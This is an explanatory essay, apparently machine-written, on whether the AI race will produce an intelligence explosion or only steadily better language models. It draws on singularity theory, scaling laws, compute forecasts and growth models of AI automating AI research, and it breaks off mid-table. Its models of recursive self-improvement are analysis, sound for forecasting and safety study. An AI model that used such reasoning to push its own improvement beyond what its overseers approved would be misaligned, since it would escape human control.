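# Is the AI race heading for a technological singularity or for better language models?

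## What the question asks

The AI race is the competition among a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments are increasingly involved. Some observers expect the race to lead to a technological singularity, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each generation builds a better one faster than the last, and change soon becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Others expect language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to keep improving at a pace that depends on how much money, computing power and human effort the companies put into them.

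A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that a computer gradually adjusts until the network predicts text well. Given the start of a passage, it estimates what comes next. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in *Large Language Models*, trace today's models to the Transformer, a network design that handles long stretches of text, and to GPT-3, with which OpenAI showed in 2020 how much a model gains from greater size and more training data. Developers then train the network to answer questions, to reason at length before it answers, and to use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1. Its engineers took an existing model, gave it hard problems, and, when its answers were right, trained it to do more of what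 it had done.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given date and, loosely, the few companies that build them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released within a ten-day period that month, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max during the same period. Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, also compete, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered their summer models. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Indian news site Amar Ujala, counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026, 12 of them between 7 October and 18 November. Several of the 44 are small, cheap versions of larger models, so the count is a better guide to how often companies release models than to how fast the best systems improve.

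Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of answers a model gets right. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A high score means that a model does well on test tasks, which overlaps only partly with being useful. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 kinds of business department and found a correlation of 0.34 between a new model's benchmark gains in a department's work and the growth in that department's use of frontier models. This correlation is weak, and with only 19 departments it could be due to chance. Individual users' judgments can also differ from the scores. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessors,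 and he continued to work mostly with Claude Opus 5.5.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to technological progress in a 1950s conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam later reported. Writers have since used it for at least three separate claims, which Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He noted that the mild versions of these claims support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict.

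The statistician Irving John Good made the claim that Yudkowsky classifies as "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated to 1965). Good opened by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

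Good was wrong about the date, and his argument has a gap. It establishes that the next machine would be better, but not how much better or how much work that would take. If each round of improvement brought less than the one before, the process would slow to a halt. Yudkowsky closes the gap with a condition he takes from nuclear fission: each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. A machine can also improve itself without meeting Good's description. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* cites AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times and within days beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. It became superhuman at Go but no better at designing Go programs, which its human engineers still had to do.

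For the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge the heart of the matter was a limit to prediction. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's runaway process and asked what people could know about its far side. His answer was very little: at that point "our models must be discarded". AI was only one of his routes to superhuman intelligence, next to computer networks, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of this view with chess. Anyone who could say where the chess computer Deep Blue will move next would have to play at Deep Blue's level. (One can still predict that it will win, which is a reason to doubt that the future beyond such a point would be wholly opaque.)

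The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" more broadly, for the acceleration of technology as a whole. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that progress grows exponentially because each generation of tools helps people make the next, and that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His curve for computing starts with the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, long before any machine could do research. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he added that growth rates would stay finite even when they looked vertical to ordinary people. He also rejected Vinge's horizon and thought that people could say meaningful things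 about life after the singularity.

Good's claim is the one worth testing, so from here on "singularity" means an intelligence explosion in his sense. Smooth exponential improvement, as Kurzweil describes it, would do little to settle the question, because people who expect only better language models expect that too. Vinge's limit is hard to observe before someone reaches it, and a failed forecast may only show that the forecaster was careless. Good named a cause, AI doing AI research, and researchers can try to measure its strength in the laboratories where it would first operate. His sense also fits common usage. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same chain of events.

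A singularity in this sense is compatible with better language models. Ishizaki and Sugiyama sketch a self-improving system in which every generation is a language model, and they place the threshold at the point where a model can write all the code needed to train its successor. That threshold seems too low, because the successor might not be better. But the sketch shows that the disagreement is about what drives the improvement, and for some years the products could look the same either way.

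### Aim and outcome

"A race toward a singularity" can mean that the competitors want a singularity or that their competition will end in one, and either can easily be true without the other.

They coincide if a company sets out to automate AI research, succeeds, and gets the intelligence explosion it wanted. Some companies do have the first of these aims, automating AI research. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing to do it, and Scientific American's article notes that the heads of OpenAI and Meta have predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best people at nearly everything, will arrive within years.

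A company that only wants customers could also set off a runaway process. OpenAI's economists found that engineers and IT staff use its large reasoning models more than people in sales or administration do. That demand rewards a company for making its models good at technical work, which is what AI research consists of. The company's own staff then use the product to build the next one. Vinge foresaw something like this when he imagined a researcher protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers.

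The reverse case is a company that seeks superintelligence and ends up with good software. Carlini compares this to the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and then halved within five more. Astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 but not since, while satellites became part of everyday life. Someone extending the trend in the 1960s would have expected bases on the Moon. The comparison is weaker than it looks in one respect, because Moon landings earned nothing, while language models have paying users. OpenAI reports that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026, compared with 1.4-fold for all its models. These self-reported figures measure requests rather than profits, but they suggest that AI funding has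 commercial support that the Moon programme lacked.

That leaves companies that want better products and get them, as in most of the software industry. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reads like an ordinary software announcement, with the headline "A new standard for professional work" and an emphasis on lower costs. But one can infer little from a sales pitch. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for AI self-improvement (the capacity to speed up the development of new AI), a rating it had never before given a public model.

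Vinge thought that aims hardly mattered. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. But he claimed only that *if* the singularity can happen, it will. Competition supplies effort and money, but it does not affect whether a better AI makes the next improvement easy enough for the process to sustain itself, and Good's whole argument depends on that. The companies' aims still affect how hard they push and whether they would stop.

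### Three readings and their predictions

The runaway reading starts from technologies that help to make their own successors. Carlini mentions precision machinery, where each machine makes parts for a more exact one, and computer chips, which engineers design with computers built from earlier chips. In both cases, a limited number of people did the thinking. If AI did it instead, every improvement in AI would make the research workforce larger or faster, and a company could run as many copies of a good AI researcher as its computers could hold. People who hold this reading can also point out that those who announced limits on AI have often been wrong. Carlini includes himself among them. Until about 2021, he regarded language models as toys and was fairly sure that next-word prediction could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs.

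Under the scaling reading, people and money drive progress and will continue to do so. Models improve because companies spend more on computing, data and staff, and because the staff find better methods, with AI tools helping them much as earlier software did. Carlini roughly estimates that the most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later. Language models could still take over a good deal of office work without ever helping to start an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models of September 2024. Progress has continued even though Carlini thought in March 2025 that it might be fading, because OpenAI's costly GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4.

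A reading between these is that AI speeds up AI research, but the gain reaches a ceiling. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the opening stage in October 2025, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's article. He wrote that self-improving AI had not arrived, but that there was already AI that "improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". People still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided what counted as progress. If AI did half the work of a research project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish in half the time, and no further improvement in the AI's half would make it finish sooner. Yudkowsky's chain reaction could also level off. If each improvement set off only half a further improvement on average, the total gain would be twice the original and the chain would then die out. Vinge described a world without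 a singularity in similar terms, with very powerful hardware that nobody could improve further because nobody had managed to automate the design work. Carlini expected something between his two extremes, with wide margins of error.

The readings differ in what an observer should see.

| | Runaway | Levelling off | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | Each gain of a given size takes less time than the one before | Speeds up for a while, then settles at a faster pace or falls back | Steady while spending grows, slower when it does not |
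| Dependence on inputs | Progress keeps speeding up without faster growth in computing, money or staff | The same inputs yield more, up to a limit that the scarcest input sets | Progress follows the inputs closely |
| Gap between competitors | The leader pulls away, unless rivals can copy its advances | The leader gains some ground, then the gap stops growing | Small, and roughly in line with spending |
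| Effects in the economy | Growth and invention speed up far beyond past experience, beginning with AI development itself | Large gains in software and research, slower ones elsewhere | Gradual, as firms learn to use each new product |

The rate of progress is the easiest of these to look up, but it is easy to misread. Kurzweil points out that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. A point on the ECI also has no fixed meaning outside the index, so a straight line on it could be a steep curve on another measure. Even a jump in the rate proves little. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improve by 6 points a year, so much of the recent speed came with a new training method, and such methods can come from human researchers as well as from AI.

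Leads between competitors are harder to explain away, and so far they have been short. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Such short leads fit scaling better than a runaway. However, the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company that was pulling away might keep its best system for its own use. Economic effects come late whichever reading is right, because firms need time to change how they work.

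The best way to tell the readings apart is by how much progress depends on inputs. If AI came to do most of a laboratory's research and the laboratory still got no more progress from the same computing power and staff, that would be strong evidence against the runaway reading. The runaway and levelling-off readings are harder to tell apart, because in both cases progress speeds up at first. They differ only later, when the gains either keep compounding or stop.

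## How scaling improves language models without any feedback

If the scaling reading is right that people and money drive progress, a model's quality should depend in a regular way on what goes into it. Researchers have measured that dependence most closely for the loss, the number that training reduces. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. This is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

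### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for limited network size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training data. The exponents a and b set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the size penalty by about a fifth.

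A second formula, C ≈ 6ND, gives the compute, or amount of calculation, that training requires. Each training token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the network. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger network therefore has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should increase about 3.16 times. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model they built to test the law, and applies this tenfold increase in compute twice.

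| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 0.051 |

The second step costs ten times as much as the first and lowers the loss by only 70% as much.

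The exact figures are not fully reliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original paper had rounded its constants too much, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which the original team confirmed. With the corrected constants, the floor is 1.82 instead of 1.69 and the two falls are 0.053 and 0.035, so the returns still diminish at much the same rate.

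### From shrinking gains to a straight line

The ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, has climbed in a straight line even though each tenfold rise in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. Each rise still removes the same share, about 29%, of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor. If the index rises by the same number of points with each such cut, exponential growth in compute will raise it at a steady rate, because the tenfold rises come at regular intervals. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year, which makes a tenfold rise every 17 months. The ECI rises 14 points a year, so each tenfold rise would correspond to about 20 points if compute accounted for the whole increase.

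In this calculation, no model helps to make the next one. Capability rises because people buy more computers and collect more text. A capability index should therefore rise in a straight line even without self-improvement. A straight line does not rule out self-improvement, however, since AI help could be making up for research that is getting harder. A slowdown in the inputs would be more informative. If compute grew by 2.5 times a year instead of five, the same calculation would lower the slope from 14 points to about 8. If the index kept its old slope, something else would have to be contributing to the improvement.

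### Gains from better methods

Chinchilla shows how large such other gains can be. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters and took roughly the same compute to train, but DeepMind trained it on only 300 billion tokens. The published formula puts Gopher's loss at 1.993, so dividing the same compute better between parameters and text lowered the loss by almost 0.06, about four-fifths of what the next tenfold rise in compute would bring. Chinchilla also needed less compute to run, and it beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions. Developers had been following advice from 2020 that, with ten times the compute, they should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. That advice was based on experiments whose training schedule made short runs perform worse than they could have. Correcting the mistake brought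 a one-time gain in algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

Developers now deliberately depart from the equal split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company that expects many users is better off training a smaller model for longer, because it will be cheaper to run.

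The law does not cover the gains from reinforcement learning, the training on successful answers that turned an existing model into DeepSeek's R1. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, and outperformed it because OpenAI had focused on this later stage of training. A model can also use more compute when it answers, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. The developer pays for this extra compute with every answer, but pays for training only once.

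A new source of improvement, such as reinforcement learning, can temporarily speed up progress without a feedback loop. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and its total training compute grows fivefold a year. If it raises that share to 50% within a year, the compute it spends on reinforcement learning grows 250-fold. After that, the share can at most double, so reinforcement learning compute can grow little faster than the total. Progress jumps, then continues at roughly its old rate from a higher level.

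*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, applies this reasoning to models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR had found that the horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and about twice as fast afterwards. After two years at the faster pace, models have horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have given them. They keep that lead, equal to about two years of progress at the old pace, even if growth slows to that pace again. The essay forecast a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending, though it said models might instead become useful enough to speed up research.

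Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year, as of November 2026, shows no sign of that slowdown, though a single line through two years of data could hide a recent one. Another source of gains may have taken over in time to prevent it.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay gives the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward, before reinforcement learning and other later training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table above.

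GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little change in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Log-perplexity then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 through GPT-6.2 to an unreleased model. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results once OpenAI began giving it open mathematical problems. He expects new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which.

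The flat stretch fits a one-time gain fairly well. Capability indices rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's base models hardly improved, so the progress must have come mainly from reasoning training and from longer reasoning when answering. Pachocki points out that reasoning before answering makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

The steep fall in loss in 2026 needs a cause beyond steady exponential growth in compute, which brings ever smaller falls under the scaling law. The cause could be a jump in compute, better methods, or AI that helps to find better methods. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and "only in a smaller part to automation", but adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The company gave no breakdown, and outsiders cannot check the proportions. If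 its account is accurate, most of the acceleration happened without a feedback loop, but a loop has begun to contribute.

The shape of the curve is also in some doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it scored GPT-4 with the old one, which tends to cut text into shorter pieces, GPT-4's loss per token would look too low compared with its successors', and part of the flat stretch would come from the change of tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. Microsoft has since scored its own MAI-2 Base on the same text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes it less likely that OpenAI's models do well merely because they have picked up the company's coding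 habits.

Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach on this text. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach that limit, even while each small reduction in perplexity brings a larger gain in ability. If he is right, a flattening curve would be as hard to interpret as a steep one.

### How fast compute grows and what could slow it

The fivefold yearly growth since 2020 comes from larger spending and better chips. The cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year, which together give roughly a fivefold increase. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 850 times as many as Chinchilla. Companies now rarely publish such figures, so those for recent models are mostly guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest 2026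 models at 1.3 × 10^27 operations and those of 2028 at 2 × 10^28, and estimates that the 2028 models will have less than a quarter of the text they need. Under the scaling law, adding parameters would not reduce the penalty for this shortage of data.

Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, and this part will probably end first. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, the length of runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Growth would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies add chips faster.

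The supply of chips may be harder to get around. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and the leading companies have expanded faster than that by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power, for research and serving users, grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible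 only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to hit a "wall", because existing chips keep working, new ones improve, and researchers can still find better methods on a fixed budget.

Journalists disagree about which shortage comes first. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported too few chips to fill the data centres being built. That autumn, The Week's *Data centers* described shortages of gas turbines, grid connections, workers and permits, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of the planned capacity may be built in the near term. By November, Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* named capital and politics as the main obstacles, after lenders turned away from smaller cloud companies and American voters showed they opposed new data centres. Any of these could slow the supply of inputs,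 which would show how much progress depends on those inputs.

### Are language models a dead end?

Some researchers think that no amount of scaling will bring language models to human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds this view partly because errors compound. If each step of an answer goes wrong with probability e, and no error can be repaired, an answer of n steps is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 steps is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps almost never. He also argues that text contains little of what a child learns from seeing and handling things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that these networks do badly on problems unlike those in their training data.

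The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the first and third of these reasons. Mowshowitz's Thanksgiving newsletter reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At one irreparable error per thousand lines, a proof of 76,000 lines would be correct about once in 10^33 attempts. LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors can't be repaired, which is false when a system can find its errors and try again. A model also could not have copied the solution to an open problem from its training data, although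 it may have combined known techniques.

LeCun's second reason still holds, because a proof doesn't show how well a model understands the physical world. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check the work. AI systems have a weaker record on tasks without such a check, and the same newsletter calls them "remarkably bad" at writing, though some users praise Google's Gemini Neon for it. In December, Mowshowitz noted a dispute even within mathematics, over whether an OpenAI paper had built new theory or had failed to cite earlier work. The systems behind these results combine a text predictor with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and outside tools, so someone could accept all the results and still hold that next-token prediction *alone* is a dead end.

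An intelligence explosion may not require general intelligence, though. A system that cannot cook a meal or write a good novel could still automate AI research if it can write code, run experiments and judge which ideas are worth the compute. Computers can check much of the coding, but judgments about ideas are harder to check, and the sceptics' doubts carry more weight there.

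## When AI research could feed on itself

Even an AI system that could do all the work of AI research might not start an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good assumed that the gains would keep coming when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines surpassed people at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into premises in *The Singularity* (2010), which makes it easier to see where it could fail.

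### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

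"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing keeps people or machines from using the abilities they have. A defeater could be a nuclear war, a ban, or unwillingness to go on. Chalmers thought bans and unwillingness were the most likely. But when he discussed this at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

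Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually simulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. The second premise depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", or easy to improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because, as Chalmers points out, doing it better doesn't produce smarter children. Scaling looks extendible, since the same basic approach has produced better models for years with more compute and better methods. Only an obstacle exactly at the human level would stop it there.

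The argument depends most on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its maker can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on, the series has no upper limit. If the successor gains only 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on, the series never gets more than about 21% beyond its starting point. In support of the thesis, Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between the computer pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

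David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with the Turing example. Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries remained, so his case tells us little about the hundredth round of improvement. Also, many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Both criticisms seem right, and one example could never have established a claim about every later generation. But Chalmers needs only the weaker thesis that the proportionality lasts for enough rounds to reach superintelligence.

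It is also unclear what a 10% increase in intelligence would be. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence", so that it needs only an ability that amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Programming might qualify. Whether other abilities would explode too depends on how closely they track the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a case where AI gets better at optimising algorithms at an accelerating rate, perhaps along with mathematics, coding and other work that is easy to check, while most of the economy is little affected.

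### The growth model

Software efficiency is easier to put a number on than intelligence. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. To explain such gains they start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 as a model of innovation in general:

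dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and R is the research input. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at any moment, and if it is 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as much. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

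growth rate = R^λ / A^β

Efficiency grows faster with more research but more slowly as past gains accumulate, so progress slows if the research staff stays constant. If research input grows by a steady percentage each year, efficiency eventually grows steadily too, at about λ/β times that rate. This ratio, r, is the feedback strength. At r = 1.2, each doubling of all the research done so far brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. The model does not include feedback yet. It is a mathematical form of the scaling reading, in which progress lasts as long as people keep putting more in.

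Feedback begins when AI does the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this feedback doesn't require more chips. If a company's software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them, as they did with Chinchilla. R is then proportional to A, and substituting A for R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β).

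If λ is larger than β, r is above 1, and every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If λ is smaller, each gain lowers the growth rate and progress slows. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is 0.83 and the factor is 0.89. With λ = 1 and r = 0.7, β is 1.43 and the factor is 1.35.

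| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.89 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Length of the tenth doubling, if the first takes 1 year | 0.35 years | 1 year | 14.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) | 6.3 years | 10 years | 53 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 9.2 years | never | never |

A feedback strength below 1 can still produce large gains. Suppose that replacing human researchers with AI multiplies the research input by ten on the first day. With λ = 1, the growth rate also jumps tenfold, whatever r is. At r = 0.7 it then starts to fall, but by the time it returns to its old level, efficiency will have doubled almost eight times, a 200-fold gain, in the time that about three doublings used to take. People living through the early part of this could easily mistake it for a runaway, even though growth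 would already be slowing.

It is also possible to miss self-amplification, because a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. At r = 1.2, the second doubling takes only 11% less time than the first, a difference nobody would notice in noisy data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Progress can be rapid without self-amplification, since more productive research can speed everything up and leave the reproduction number unchanged, much as the tenfold jump above left r at 0.7.

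### Why the curve cannot reach infinity

In the first column of the table, an infinite number of doublings fits into about nine years because each takes less time than the last. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a steeper example in 1985. It assumes that computers double in speed every two years and that AI of human ability takes over the work of speeding them up. After the first doubling the AI thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" because the AI gets faster without having to become any cleverer.

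Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes in the infinity. Efficiency has a limit because every program needs some computation, and some parts of an AI system may be close to their limits. If the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic already use half of a chip's capacity, improving them can at most double their speed. Physics and the supply of energy also limit what any number of AI researchers could achieve.

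A second limit is the time that one trip around the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help find the next one. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a year, and because each adds a finite amount, the total stays finite. Ord proves that infinite growth in a finite time requires generation times that shrink quickly toward zero. Halving the time with each trip would be fast enough, but cutting it to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the first trip's time, and so on, would not.

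That rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but growth could still be extremely fast. A system that adds the square of its current ability in each one-year cycle would go from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. Ord concludes that models that include generation times normally produce growth that is faster than any exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

Which limit comes first depends partly on how long the first doubling takes. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, doublings don't get as short as a month until efficiency has risen about four-million-fold, and software may well reach its ceiling before then. If the first doubling takes two months, doublings shorten to a month after a 64-fold gain, and the time needed to train each new model would begin to matter much sooner. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence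 explosion be?*, therefore treat the distance to the ceiling as a separate quantity from r, the initial speed-up from automation, and the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.

World population shows how a curve that fits past growth well can fail when growth meets a limit. Thorstad cites a 1960 model, made when population growth had been accelerating, that projected an infinite population in 2026. The actual number is around eight billion, and the projections he cites level off near eleven billion. Ord would reply that such a curve may still describe the middle of the process well. But it matters enormously whether an intelligence explosion ends after a tenfold gain or a millionfold one, and we cannot determine which from the equation alone.

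### Four loops and how fast they turn

The model so far holds the number of chips fixed, so it describes a feedback loop in software alone. AI could also help design better chips, manufacture more of them, or earn the money to buy them.

| Loop | What has to happen before the next turn | Rough time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Test the new method, then change the tools around a model, adjust the model, or train a new one | Days to months |
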